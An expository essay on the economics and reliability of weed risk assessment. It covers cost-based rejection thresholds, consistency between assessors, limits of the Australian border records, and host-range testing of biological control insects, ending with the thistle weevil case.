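A probability of 6% or 19% does not settle whether to reject a plant. That also depends on what each mistake costs. Let B be the benefit a country gives up by rejecting a harmless plant, L the net loss from admitting one that becomes invasive, and q the plant's probability of becoming invasive, given its score. Admitting the plant brings an expected gain of (1 − q)B and an expected loss of qL. Rejection pays when the expected loss is larger:

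qL > (1 − q)B

Rearranging this gives the cut-off:

q > B / (B + L)

If one weed is as bad as losing 19 harmless plants, for example, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%. An agency that follows the rule would reject a plant with a 6% chance of becoming a weed, knowing that it is probably harmless.

*Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (Springborn, Schmidt and Drake, 2011) estimates that rejecting a species costs the country up to $410,000 in lost trade benefits, and that an invasion causes $9.32 million in losses. An invasive plant also brings trade benefits, so the net loss from admitting one is $8.91 million. The cut-off is therefore 0.41 / (0.41 + 8.91), or 4.4%. The paper's lower estimates, $281,000 and $6.39 million, give the same cut-off.

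Under the higher estimates and the six-region accuracy figures, rejecting every flagged plant would pay at a base rate of 2%. An agency that screened 1,000 plants would avoid $160 million in losses from 18 invasions and give up 294 harmless plants worth $121 million.

| Base rate | Share of flagged plants that are harmless | Net gain from rejecting all flagged plants | Loss per invasion at which the gain disappears |
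|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | $40 million | $7.1 million |
| 10% | 75% | $691 million | $1.6 million |
| 20% | 57% | $1,505 million | $1.0 million |

So a screen can pay for itself even if it is wrong about 94% of the plants it flags. At that base rate, though, the agency would do better to admit every plant if the true loss per invasion were a quarter lower than Springborn and his colleagues estimated. At a base rate of 10%, screening would still be worthwhile unless the true loss were less than about a fifth of their estimate.

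An agency can do better by applying the cut-off to each group of plants separately. With the Florida rates and a 2% base rate, the probability of harm is well above 4.4% for plants that the WRA rejects and well below it for plants in the middle band. Rejecting only the first group would gain about $132 million per 1,000 plants. Also rejecting the middle band would reduce that gain by about $62 million. On these figures, an agency should look for reasons to admit plants in the middle band instead of keeping them out by default. The wide interval that Caley and his colleagues found for a score of 5 makes this less certain.

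To estimate the benefits of screening, Springborn and his colleagues built a statistical model that classifies plants by their attributes, rather than using the WRA. Their data covered 4,953 species in the United States, 22.4% of them weeds. The model caught only 59% of weeds and wrongly flagged 23% of harmless plants, but they still expected it to bring a net benefit of $100,000 to $140,000 for each species screened.

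They did not give the base rate behind this benefit, but their other figures imply about 4.4%, if the alternative is to admit every plant. The benefit is very sensitive to the base rate, and at 2% the same figures give about $13,000 per species. Below about 1.8%, even flagged plants have a risk under the cut-off, so the country would do better to admit everything. Above about 8%, even cleared plants have a risk over it, so the country would do better to reject everything. A fairly weak screen like this one is therefore useful only within a narrow range of base rates. A screen with the WRA's average accuracy is useful over a much wider range, from about 1.5% to 24%.

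In 2012, Schmidt, Springborn and Drake published a version of the model in *Bioeconomic forecasting of invasive species by ecological syndrome*, which combined the biological and economic parts. The University of Georgia's *Screening horticultural imports* reports a net benefit of at least $80,000 to $140,000 per species. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports $54,000 to $141,000 per species from a similar analysis of imported reptiles and amphibians. That range assumes that species which establish do mid-range damage, so it could be too high or too low if typical damage differs.

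### Benefits and losses over time

The best-known reply to Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune is an economic analysis of Australia's screening programme, *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits* (Keller, Lodge and Finnoff, 2007). Keller and colleagues accepted that a screen would exclude many harmless plants for every invader it stopped. They calculated, over periods from 10 to 500 years, whether the harm it prevented was worth more than the trade it blocked.

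The losses from the two kinds of mistake build up differently over time. A country that rejects a harmless plant gives up the profits and enjoyment it would have brought each year. If the country admits an invader, it may see no damage for decades, but then it suffers losses every year, since people rarely manage to eradicate an established invader.

As an invented example, suppose that each of the 312 plants that the WRA flags at a 2% base rate would have brought $1,000 a year in benefits. After a delay of 20 years, each of the 18 weeds among them would have begun to do $40,000 of damage a year.

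| Years since rejection | Benefits given up | Damage avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.1 million | $0 | −$3.1 million |
| 20 | $6.2 million | $0 | −$6.2 million |
| 50 | $15.6 million | $21.6 million | +$6.0 million |
| 100 | $31.2 million | $57.6 million | +$26.4 million |

The programme breaks even after about 35 years. A government that looked only ten years ahead would scrap it.

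The table counts a dollar in 100 years the same as a dollar now, but economists usually discount future amounts. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the programme still pays for itself eventually. At 5%, it never does, because the damage it prevents would come too late to outweigh the early loss of trade. Whether screening is worthwhile therefore depends on the discount rate as well as the biology of the plants.

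Keller and his colleagues found that the Australian programme brought net economic benefits. They used an accuracy of nearly 90%, according to *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006), and Lodge argued that they had underestimated the benefits because they assumed low financial damage from invaders. That assumption makes their conclusion more robust to errors in the damage estimates, but not to a base rate far below the one they assumed or to their use of an accuracy figure from retrospective tests.

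Lodge and colleagues later gave two general reasons why screening should pay despite its many false positives. First, an extra species adds little to the total value of trade. A gardener who cannot buy one flowering shrub will usually buy another, so the country loses only the difference in value between them. Second, a typical invader does far more damage than a typical traded species brings in benefits. In the rule, B is therefore small and L is large, so the cut-off is low.

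Smith was critical of screening, but evidence she cited supports the point about small benefits. Lonsdale had traced 463 grasses and legumes introduced to northern Australia as pasture plants. Although agricultural scientists had specially chosen them, fewer than 1% became useful without also causing weed problems, while 13% became weeds and 96% were of no use. At a base rate of 13%, the case for screening would be strong even if invasions cost much less than Springborn and his colleagues estimated.

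Averages like these suit ornamental plants better than crops. Most new crops may be worth little, but a few become staples like wheat or soybeans, which are far harder to replace than an ornamental. An agency that used the average B for every application would reject a promising crop as readily as a new hedge plant. Smith, Tekiela and Barney had the same worry about bioenergy plants. The rule can allow for this if assessors estimate B for each application, though an importer has an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

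### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept Bayes' theorem and agree that most rejected plants would have been harmless. They disagree about the base rate and the ratio of L to B, which together determine whether rejection pays. At a 2% base rate, Smith's 85% accurate screen rejects 17 weeds and 147 harmless plants for every 1,000 plants screened. Rejection therefore pays if admitting a weed costs at least 8.6 times as much as losing a harmless plant. Springborn and his colleagues put that ratio at about 22, so by their estimate the agency should reject the plants the screen flags.

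A lower base rate reverses this. In 1994 Panetta and colleagues estimated that only 0.23% of the plant species imported to Australia had become weeds so far. At that rate, and with the WRA's average accuracy, the ratio would have to be about 145 before it paid to reject every flagged plant. The estimate may leave out future weeds that have not yet had time to spread. For ornamental plants, the British nursery sample and worldwide invasion rates give a rough estimate of 1.4–2%, which is close to the break-even point of 1.5%. On US costs, it is hard to say whether rejecting every flagged ornamental plant pays. Rejecting only those with high scores would be much easier to defend.

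Caley and his colleagues noted that the WRA's three outcomes are consistent with a high expected cost of mistakenly admitting a weed. Keeping out a plant with a 2% chance of becoming a weed, as the WRA does provisionally at a score of 1, makes economic sense only if L is at least 49 times B. Pheloung did not choose the threshold by estimating L and B, so an agency that adopts it also adopts a ratio that nobody has checked.

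Estimates of L are poor, with errors in both directions. *The impacts of biological invasions* (2025) describes the first widely cited national totals, published by Pimentel and colleagues in 2000, as biased by speculative extrapolation and inconsistent methods. It also notes that lost native species and damaged landscapes are difficult or impossible to price. *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs* (2023) concludes that even the newer estimates capture only a fraction of the total cost. Critics object that the main database of invasion costs leaves out the benefits of introduced species.

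The average loss is especially hard to estimate because a small minority of invaders cause most of the damage. Suppose 99 invasive plants cost $1 million each and one costs $833 million. The average is $9.3 million, close to the figure Springborn and his colleagues used. If researchers leave out the $833 million plant, the average falls to $1 million, and the cut-off for rejecting a plant worth $410,000 rises from 4.4% to 41%. Whether screening appears to pay can therefore depend on whether the sample includes a single very costly invader.

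Simberloff (2006), in *Risk Assessments, Blacklists, and White Lists for Introduced Species*, saw such problems as a reason to distrust quantified risk altogether. He argued that biologists and economists can predict the probability and cost of an invasion only with enormous margins of error, and that publishing a figure may give the public "a false sense of knowledge and security". Unlike a chemical spill, an introduced species moves by itself, reproduces, evolves and interacts with other species, including ones that arrive later. Ornamental fig trees grew in south Florida for at least a century without spreading, because the wasps that pollinate them were absent. When the wasp that pollinates one species arrived, that fig began to spread into natural areas, which no score based on its earlier behaviour in Florida would have predicted.

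In 1999, Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune doubted that anyone could predict invasions reliably, and saw this as a reason to consider ignoring the screen, which lets plants in. Simberloff shared their doubt but drew the opposite lesson. He wanted the United States to adopt a white list, much like Australia's permitted list. In 1994, Lonsdale had suggested an even stricter policy of predicting which plants would be useful and admitting only those. Smith thought this might be easier than predicting weeds but too radical for quarantine agencies to accept.

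Their choice of default matters because wrongly rejecting a plant is easier to undo than wrongly admitting one. An agency can admit a rejected plant ten years later, when botanists know more, and the country loses only ten years of benefits, but the agency can seldom get rid of a weed it has let in. The simple rule treats each decision as final, so it understates the case for waiting when better evidence is likely to arrive soon.

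## Agreement between assessors and records from border systems

Another assessor might have given the same plant a different score, but the calculations of when rejection is worthwhile treat the score as a fixed property of the plant. The sabiá, for example, would not have been rejected outright if Chimera had left the question on shade tolerance blank.

Overall accuracy can stay steady despite such differences, as Onderdonk and colleagues found in Florida, even when the verdicts on individual plants change, because some plants move up across a threshold while others move down. Shared guidance helps, but it doesn't seem to guarantee comparable results, since the Canadian team's high scores remain unexplained.

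### Several assessors, one species

Having several people score the same species independently measures their agreement directly. González-Moreno, Lazzaro and colleagues (2019) did this in *Consistency of impact assessment protocols for non-native species*, with 89 invasion specialists, 57 species foreign to all or part of Europe and 11 scoring schemes, including FISK, the fish kit derived from the WRA. Five to eight specialists scored each species, using literature they chose themselves. They completed 2,614 assessments in total.

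The team measured disagreement with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. If five assessors rate a species 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the analyst rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the CV is 35%. The average CV in the study was 40%. Assessors agreed completely in only 10% of the combinations of species and scheme, and the highest CV was 223%.

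That maximum sounds worse than it is because the CV depends heavily on whether a species scores low or high. Five invented sets of ratings on a three-level scale (low = 0, medium = 0.5, high = 1) illustrate this.

| Five assessors' ratings | Mean | CV |
|---|---|---|
| Four low, one medium | 0.1 | 223.6% |
| Four low, one high | 0.2 | 223.6% |
| Two low, one medium, two high | 0.5 | 100% |
| Four high, one low | 0.8 | 55.9% |
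| Four high, one medium | 0.9 | 24.8% |

In the top and bottom rows, one assessor differs from the other four by one level, yet the CV is nine times higher in the top row. The highest published CV matches the first two rows, where four assessors give the lowest possible rating and the fifth gives any higher rating. This maximum occurred six times, including once for the Asian tiger mosquito.

Bernardo Madrid, González Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency in impact assessments of invasive species is generally high*, reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing assessors' answers to individual questions instead of their final scores. They measured agreement between assessors across 1,742 assessments of 60 species under seven schemes, and found that consistency was high in 67% of the assessments and low in 13%.

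The two results are compatible. Harmonia+, a Belgian scheme, was among the least consistent for final scores in 2019 and among the most consistent for individual answers in 2022. Part of the difference may come from the statistics, but the way a scheme combines answers can also enlarge or hide small disagreements.

For a border screen, the most useful measure of agreement is whether two assessors reach the same verdict. If they agree on 95% of the WRA's 49 questions, they will still differ on two or three, which is enough to change the verdict on the sabiá. Two assessors who give another plant 15 and 22 disagree far more about the score, but both reject it. Agreement on verdicts will therefore be lowest for plants that score near a threshold, and an agency could concentrate its second opinions on those plants.

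A species' ranking also depends on the scheme used. González-Moreno and colleagues compared how six of their schemes ranked the species, and the correlations between pairs of schemes ranged from 0.16 to 0.77, averaging 0.55. Schemes that counted only environmental damage tended to agree with one another, as did schemes that also counted economic and social damage. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as harm, so training assessors better would not remove it.

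### Getting assessors to agree

Assessors in the 2019 study agreed more when they knew the species well and when the scheme demanded more expertise. They also agreed more when the final score had three levels instead of five or more, partly because a coarse scale leaves less room to differ. The number of questions made no clear difference, so a shorter form would not necessarily give more consistent results.

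The amount of published research on a species also had no clear effect on agreement in either study. A large literature gives assessors more conflicting results to choose from, which may be why they don't agree more about well-studied animals. González-Moreno and colleagues suggested that experts may rely on the studies they know best, such as those by colleagues in their own region.

Letting assessors see each other's work can also raise agreement. *Options for reducing uncertainty in impact classification* describes a test on 100 alien insects, each classified by two people working independently. Agreement was fairly low at first. After the researchers revised the guidelines and let each assessor see the other's assessment, agreement on the type of harm, its severity and the assessor's confidence improved by 20–30%.

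Assessors disagreed most often because their searches for information were incomplete or because the evidence was unclear about how, or how much, an insect did harm. Seeing a colleague's notes corrects a real mistake when an assessor has missed a paper, but it may only persuade the assessor to defer when the evidence is unclear. The researchers changed the guidelines and the access to colleagues' notes at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone.

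Turbé, Strubbe and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the assessments*, tried to limit deference. They brought 16 experts to a two-day workshop on two parakeets that live wild in Europe, and deliberately included people known to disagree about the birds. Everyone received the same collection of more than 40 publications beforehand. On the first day the experts scored the birds alone. On the second, they scored the ring-necked parakeet again as a group, using two of the four schemes under study:

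1. A facilitator showed how the individual answers to a question were distributed and summarised the evidence.
2. The experts discussed it, then voted at the same time and anonymously, with handheld clickers.
3. If two-thirds agreed, the group adopted the answer. Otherwise it discussed the question again and voted up to twice more.

Anonymous voting makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Turbé and colleagues concluded that group scoring reduced disagreement and recommended it for decisions about managing invasive species. The two-thirds rule still allows five of the 16 experts to dissent, so an agency that publishes only the agreed answer leaves out how contested it was.

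None of these exercises compared the scores with later damage, so they measured consistency, not accuracy. Assessors can agree on a wrong answer, particularly if they have all read the same sources. But inconsistency limits accuracy, because if two assessors reach opposite verdicts on the same plant, at least one of them is wrong.

### Who does the scoring

The survey by Canavan and colleagues gives some idea of how assessors work outside such experiments. The team advertised it in English on Twitter and on two email lists for ecologists and invasive species specialists, and wrote to people who had published papers on risk assessment. It received 262 responses and kept the 107 that were at least 80% complete. Most came from English-speaking countries and Europe, and 64% of respondents had doctorates. The sample therefore probably represents researchers better than it represents quarantine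 officers.

Respondents named 46 tools, at least 16 of which were versions or descendants of the WRA. In the previous three years, 44% of respondents had completed fewer than ten assessments. An assessment typically took respondents weeks to months, whereas a WRA score takes a day of reading.

Of the respondents, 73% wanted assessors to complete training or certification before starting work. The most common estimate of the training needed was 17 to 40 hours, and another 23% suggested up to 160 hours. Only 3% thought an assessor needed a doctorate. South Africa has offered a course since 2018 and had certified 52 people by April 2024.

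Peer review was common but often internal. Some 88% of respondents said their assessments included it, and 61% said they always did. Among those whose work was reviewed, 40% relied entirely on colleagues in their own organisation, who may tend to interpret evidence the same way. Public comment was less common. 41% of respondents never invited it and 20% always did. Importers and land managers sometimes know things about a plant that are not in the literature, and they have little chance to correct an assessment if nobody asks them.

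About 93% of assessors recorded their uncertainty or confidence at least some of the time. Officials can use these ratings to see which answers an assessor doubted. The ratings would be more useful if someone checked whether confident answers were right more often than doubtful ones.

Respondents also named 107 databases they used frequently, nearly all free to access. Canavan and colleagues warned that some are out of date, and that much of the information in some can't be traced to evidence. An error in a popular database can enter many assessments. Assessors who copy the error will agree, and a reviewer who checks the same database won't catch it.

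### Eight years of Australian decisions

Records from border systems show how officials use a screen on plants that people want to import. *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) covers Australian assessments made after the WRA came into force in 1997. The assessed plants were those proposed for import and those held in Australian genetic resource centres, which store seed and other plant material.

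The team wanted to know which answers drove the verdicts, so it fitted a classification tree, a sequence of simple questions in which each answer determines the next. Out of 35 variables, the tree needed only five:

- whether people spread the plant unintentionally
- whether it has a weedy relative in the same genus
- whether it is a weed elsewhere
- whether it tolerates or benefits from cutting, cultivation or fire
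- whether it reproduces vegetatively, for example from fragments or runners

These five variables gave the same outcome as the full WRA for 71% of species. A second tree left out the variables that involve people and used four: broad climate suitability, reproduction within a year, self-fertilisation and, as in the first tree, tolerance of cutting, cultivation or fire. It matched the full WRA for 65% of species.

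A short questionnaire can therefore reproduce most of the decisions, which fits the suspicion that many of the 49 questions add little. But the other questions changed the outcome for about three species in ten, which is too many for an agency to drop those questions without knowing which version was right. The 71% agreement is also hard to judge without a baseline. If officials had rejected 60% of the plants, for instance, a rule that rejected every plant would have matched 60% of their decisions.

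Weber and colleagues noted that weediness elsewhere was not the first question in the five-variable tree, and took this as a sign that the WRA can catch plants with no history as weeds. The tree's structure does show that the WRA can give such plants high scores. But the records can't establish whether those plants would have become weeds in Australia, because officials kept them out.

The same gap affects the results for plant families. Species in the goosefoot and grass families were the most likely to be rejected, and palms and the Flacourtiaceae, a group of mostly tropical trees and shrubs, were the most likely to be accepted. Frequent rejection of grasses could be correct, since many are serious weeds, but in Smith's re-analysis the WRA also flagged every harmless grass. Border records would look similar whether the system correctly stopped weedy grasses or stopped grasses indiscriminately.

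### What a border agency cannot observe

Selective verification hides only one kind of mistake. If an admitted plant becomes a weed, officials can see that the screen missed it, so a working system gathers evidence about false negatives but almost none about false positives. (A developer that withholds an AI model from release learns equally little about whether it needed to.)

The missing half matters because a useful screen and a useless one can produce the same results among the plants they clear. If 2% of plants would become weeds, the WRA at its average accuracy would clear 688 of 1,000 plants, two of them weeds. In a country where only three in 1,000 plants would become weeds, a screen that rejected 312 of them at random would also clear 688, including about two weeds.

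| | Accurate screen, 2% base rate | Random rejection, 0.3% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plants admitted | 688 | 688 |
| Weeds among them | 2 | 2 |
| Plants rejected | 312 | 312 |
| Weeds among them | 18 | 1 |

Officials see only the first three rows, which are identical for both screens. The accurate screen has prevented 18 invasions, while the useless screen has prevented one and kept out 311 harmless plants. A low rate of weeds among admitted plants is therefore weak evidence that a screen works, unless somebody knows the base rate from another source.

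Even when screening wrongly admits a weed, the mistake can take decades to show, because many weeds grow unnoticed for that long before they spread. According to the Department of Agriculture, a committee of officials reviewed the Weed Risk Assessment after seven years and found that it was generally considered robust and effective. This finding could reflect how well the system ran and what its users thought of it, but seven years was too short to reveal most of the weeds it had let in.

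Some organisations can fill the gap by experiment. A bank can lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse, count how many repay, and absorb the losses. A weed that escapes from an experiment may be impossible to remove, so a border agency can experiment much less and has to rely on weaker methods.

The most promising test of the screen is to follow rejected species in countries that let them in. Researchers would identify plants that Australia rejected but that nurseries sell in a country with a similar climate, then compare them decades later with plants that both countries admitted. If the rejected plants became weeds much more often, this would show that the screen can distinguish future weeds from other plants. The 100 recent arrivals in the United States that Gordon and her colleagues scored would suit such a study.

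Researchers would need to keep the original scores. If a rejected plant spreads in California and an assessor then scores it again, it will earn points for being a weed elsewhere, and the screen will seem to have predicted a spread that the new score already includes. A good record abroad is also incomplete evidence of safety. People may have planted only a few specimens there, or the plant may lack a pollinator or other partner species that it would find in Australia. Florida's ornamental figs, for example, grew there before the wasps that pollinate them arrived.

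Another method uses only the admitted plants. If those that scored 0 become weeds more often than those that scored −10, the score has some predictive value, and plants above the threshold are probably riskier still. But with two weeds among 688 plants, an agency would wait a long time for enough cases to see a trend. It would also have to extrapolate to plants that scored higher than any it had admitted.

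Field trials could supply direct evidence about plants in the middle band. Smith thought such trials would be costly and slow, and hazardous if run in Australia. She proposed abolishing the "evaluate further" outcome, so that every plant would be accepted or rejected. That would simplify decisions, but it would also end one of the few official routes for studying plants that were not accepted on their scores.

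Smith recommended using import records to calculate the base rate, meaning how often newly introduced species become weeds. Records from before 1997 would be the most useful, because the WRA has filtered the plants admitted since then. But she found that nobody had kept a reliable record of how many species people brought to Australia, or how often, after the first 20 years of European settlement.

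### Plants already in the country

Judging the WRA by whether Australia has had fewer new weeds since 1997 would be misleading, because the permitted list exempted most plants that were already present.

The exempt group is large. The Department of Agriculture's *Reasons for the weed risk assessment system* counts close to 29,000 introduced plant species in Australia, of which about 3,300 have naturalised. The remaining species, more than 25,000, grow in gardens, farms and collections and have not yet formed wild populations. If only 2% of them did, Australia would gain more than 500 naturalised plants, even with no mistakes at the border.

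Before the WRA, about 11 introduced plants naturalised in Australia each year, according to figures that Smith cites. At that rate, about 320 species would have naturalised between 1997 and 2026. Many would have arrived long before screening began, so even a perfect screen might have reduced the total only slightly by now. A government that saw little change could wrongly conclude that screening had failed. It could also wrongly credit the WRA with a fall that happened because gardeners had lost interest in exotic plants.

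Weeds that arrive by accident also need separate treatment, since no importer submits them for scoring. Smith cites an estimate that about 18% of Australia's major weeds arrived this way. The source of another 36% was unknown.

A fairer test would count only species first imported on purpose after 1997, and compare them with earlier imports after the same number of years in the country. For example, if 5% of plants imported in the 1960s had naturalised within 25 years, researchers would compare that figure with the share of plants admitted in 1998 that had naturalised by 2023. Even this test is difficult because records of earlier imports are poor, though researchers could partly reconstruct those records from old nursery catalogues, as in the British study of nineteenth-century ornamentals.

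The exemption can also add to the risk from plants already present. Smith was concerned that Australia allowed further imports of naturalised species because they were already there. A plant with one small wild population may do little harm, but repeated imports raise its propagule pressure, can carry it to new regions, and may bring in varieties better suited to the country. The list records presence only as yes or no, but the danger depends on how many plants there are and where they grow.

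Other places assess some of these plants. According to EPPO, the European and Mediterranean plant protection organisation, researchers in the Galápagos Islands use the WRA on recent imports as well as future ones. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, has one assessment for foreign plants already growing in the state's natural areas and another, based on the WRA, for plants not yet found there. It uses the second one again if a new use, such as growing a plant for energy, could greatly increase the number of seeds in the landscape. A third procedure covers individual cultivars and hybrids.

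Keeping both kinds of assessment would also help Florida check its predictions. If a plant that scored low later appears in a natural area, assessors can record what it does there and compare that with its original score. They could also look for false positives by tracking any high-scoring plants that people grow anyway.

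## Laboratory tests of biological control insects compared with field results

People also release foreign insects on purpose to feed on weeds, a practice called biological control. Its record allows a more direct check on prediction than border records do. Before release, researchers put the insect on living plants and measure what it eats and where it breeds, rather than scoring a questionnaire. After release, they can look for it on the same kinds of plants outdoors. They also usually know the propagule pressure. *Parallel concepts and future opportunities across the biological control and invasion sciences* (Cuthbert, Baso and colleagues) describes biological control as a "planned invasion" in which people choose how many individuals to release.

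Selective verification is less of a problem here too, because each released insect comes with separate predictions for many plants. Nobody learns what a rejected insect would have done, but regulators have sometimes released an insect that could live on a native plant in the laboratory. Researchers could then check in the field whether the laboratory result was a false positive.

### Testing an insect before release

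Researchers first list the non-target plants, which are any plants besides the weed that the insect might attack. They include more close relatives of the weed than distant ones, because related plants tend to share the traits a specialised insect uses to recognise its food. They usually add crops and plants that grow in the same places as the weed.

Practical limits also affect which plants are tested. *Field Assessment of the Host Range of Aculus mosoniensis* covers a mite proposed for use against tree of heaven in Europe, where the tree has no native relatives in its own family. The researchers chose 14 plants from those Italian nurseries could supply, some because they belong to the same order as the tree and others for their economic value or similar ecology.

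The trials then become steadily more natural:

1. In a no-choice test, researchers confine the insect with one plant species, so it must accept the plant or go without. They measure how many larvae survive and how many eggs the females lay.
2. In a choice test, they put the weed and other plants in the same cage and compare feeding and egg-laying.
3. In an open-field test, they set out the plants in a plot, often in the insect's native region, where it is free to leave.

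*Successes We May Not Have Had* (Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes an insect's fundamental host range, the plants on which it can complete its life cycle, from its realised host range, the plants it uses in the wild. No-choice tests measure the fundamental range, which is usually wider. *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* shows how much wider the fundamental range was for a moth that feeds on oxeye daisy.

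| Test | Non-target species tested | Species accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No-choice | 74 | 11 (larvae developed at least partly) |
| Choice, in cages | 10 | 5 (females laid eggs) |
| Open field | 10 | 2 (females laid eggs) |

A regulator could therefore count 11 plants as at risk, or only two. The lower number is more realistic if the moth can always find oxeye daisy nearby, but the higher one is safer if the moth sometimes cannot.

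According to iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol*, the US Department of Agriculture authorises imports of these insects after an advisory group that includes Canadian and Mexican officials reviews the evidence. New Zealand's regulator also weighs the expected benefits against the risks.

### How often released insects attacked other plants

Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, reviewed 457 species released against weeds up to 2008, of which 416 were insects and most of the rest were fungi. These species had been released 1,517 times, counting each new country, source population or target weed separately. Sixty species (13%) went on to attack native or useful plants, and these attacks followed 122 of the releases (8%). Some releases led to more than one kind of attack, so there were 132 cases in total.

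| Type of attack | What happens | Cases | As a share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral damage | Insects that have run out of the weed briefly feed on unrelated plants | 19 | 1.3% |
| Spillover | Insects attack relatives of the weed, but cannot persist without the weed | 58 | 3.8% |
| Sustained attack | Insects maintain a population on the other plant, with or without the weed | 43 | 2.8% |
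| Unclear | – | 12 | 0.8% |

Only 18 species caused the 43 sustained cases. On the evidence so far, two of them, both thistle weevils, could reduce whole populations of a native plant.

Hinz and colleagues judged that 70 of the 132 cases (53%) were predicted, or could have been predicted, from what was known before release. In 58 of the other 62 cases, nobody had tested the plant that the insect later attacked. In the remaining four, researchers had tested the plant and wrongly judged it safe.

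The review gives these four misses as less than 1% of releases, but most releases led to no recorded attack, so there was nothing to miss. It is more informative to compare them with the attacks that testing could have caught. If all 70 predictable cases count as correct warnings, testing caught 70 of 74, a sensitivity of about 95%. Once the untested plants are included, it falls to 53%. The main weakness was therefore the choice of plants to test. (An AI evaluation has a similar gap when users bring tasks that no tester tried.)

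The 95% figure is probably too high, because the reviewers decided in hindsight what had been predictable. The review also doesn't give the tests' false positive rate, because it doesn't count the plants that insects accepted in cages but ignored outdoors.

The four misses had identifiable causes. A leaf beetle fed on sunflowers after pollen from its target weed landed on them. Researchers had relied on choice tests for a seed beetle and a gall wasp, although these insects could emerge when the weed was not at the right stage and only other plants were available. A moth came from a different population from the one tested, and its life cycle was also not synchronized with that of its target weed. None of the four insects significantly harmed the non-target plants.

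The record has improved over time. Before about 1960, researchers tested only crops or did no testing. They then began to test relatives of the weed, mostly from its native region, and from about 1990 they increasingly included plants native to the region of release. The share of species that caused sustained attack fell from 12% before 1960 to 1% in 1991–2008. The share of attacks that were predictable rose from 33% in 1961–1990 to 70% in 1991–2008.

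Better testing is probably part of the reason, but Hinz and colleagues note that regulators may also have become stricter. Botanists have had less time to notice attacks by recently released insects, so the latest figures may rise.

### From laboratory performance to field risk

In a cage, an insect may do well on a native plant or barely survive. In *To release or not to release?* (2015), Quentin Paynter of the New Zealand institute Landcare Research and his colleagues asked whether how well an insect does on a plant in the laboratory predicts whether it will attack that plant in the field. They used data on 23 species released in New Zealand and 38 pairings of an insect with a plant that had supported its development in no-choice tests.

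The measure is relative performance, the result on the test plant divided by the result on the weed. The combined score multiplies two of these ratios:

combined score = (survival on test plant / survival on weed) × (eggs on test plant / eggs on weed)

Suppose 40% of larvae survive on a native plant and 80% on the weed, a ratio of 0.5. If females lay 20 eggs on the native plant and 100 on the weed, the egg-laying ratio is 0.2. The combined score is the product of the two ratios, 0.1, because an insect needs both larval survival and egg-laying to build up a population.

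The researchers then compared the scores with field surveys and published records of which plants the insects used.

| Laboratory measure | Lowest score with any attack in the field | Lowest score with a population that persisted without the weed |
|---|---|---|
| Larval survival, no choice | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Eggs laid, no choice | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Eggs laid, with a choice | 0.06 | No significant relationship |
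| Combined score, no choice | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Landcare Research's *A prototype tool for calculating relative performance risk scores* treats 0.33 as a possible threshold between low and high risk, because the insects attacked no plant with a combined score below it.

Choice tests predicted field attacks on non-target plants least reliably. In one test, the broom seed beetle laid all its eggs on its target, Scotch broom. In New Zealand it also attacked tagasaste, a fodder tree that flowers earlier, because beetles that emerged early had no broom available. When Paynter removed seed-feeding insects from the choice data, the lowest test score for a plant attacked in the field rose from 0.06 to 0.57.

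No-choice tests can also overpredict harm. Larvae of the ragwort flea beetle developed on a native New Zealand plant, *Senecio wairauensis*, in the laboratory, but Paynter reports no attack on the plant in the field since the beetle's release in 1983. A regulator relying on that test alone would have blocked a very successful programme.

The 0.33 threshold needs testing on other insects, because it comes from the same data that it separates so cleanly. The sample is also small. Even if all 38 pairings had scored below the threshold, a true attack rate of 8% would produce no attacks roughly one time in twenty. Regulators had approved every insect in the sample, so it provides little evidence about the riskiest candidates. Most of the attacks were on other introduced plants, with no serious damage to native plants or crops, so the score predicts use of a plant better than it predicts harm.

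A later North American study supported the approach, according to Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts*. The study also found that common screening methods could not eliminate the risk without excluding some insects that would have attacked only their target in the field. Landcare Research describes the scoring tool as a prototype and is compiling a larger international dataset to check it.

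### The thistle weevil

The best-known case of harm involves *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a European weevil whose larvae feed in thistle flower heads and destroy the seeds. Scientists released it in North America starting in 1968 to control musk thistle, a weed from Europe and Asia. North America also has more than 90 native thistle species in a related genus, *Cirsium*.

*Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) summarizes the early tests of the weevil. In the wild in Europe, the weevil used four of 17 *Cirsium* species. In no-choice feeding tests, adults accepted 12 of 16 European thistles. The only North American species tested was wavyleaf thistle, whose leaves they ate inconsistently. Researchers tested breeding on four European thistles, two of them *Cirsium*, but not on any North American plant. Larvae completed their development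 on all four.

The researchers therefore had evidence that native thistles might be suitable hosts. They expected no major damage because the weevil preferred musk thistle and survived less well and grew smaller on *Cirsium*. They also expected it to find native thistles only at low densities, which would limit the damage. The rules did not require tests on native plants, and some ranchers considered damage to native thistles a bonus.

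Early field results seemed to support the forecast. In Montana in the 1970s, the weevil laid eggs on 98–99% of musk thistles but only 22–41% of the wavyleaf thistles growing among them. In 1984, Zwölfer and Harris, who published the test results, still thought native thistles were unlikely to become a main host.

By 2001 the weevil was using 22 native thistle species. *Host Utilization of Field-Caged Native and Introduced Thistle Species by Rhinocyllus conicus* (Wiggins, Grant and colleagues, 2010) puts the number at 25 or more. The weevil had reached sand prairie in Nebraska by 1993. Native insects already limited the seed production of Platte thistle there, and by 1996 the weevil had reduced seed production by a further 86%. The number of Platte thistles in the study plots then fell sharply.

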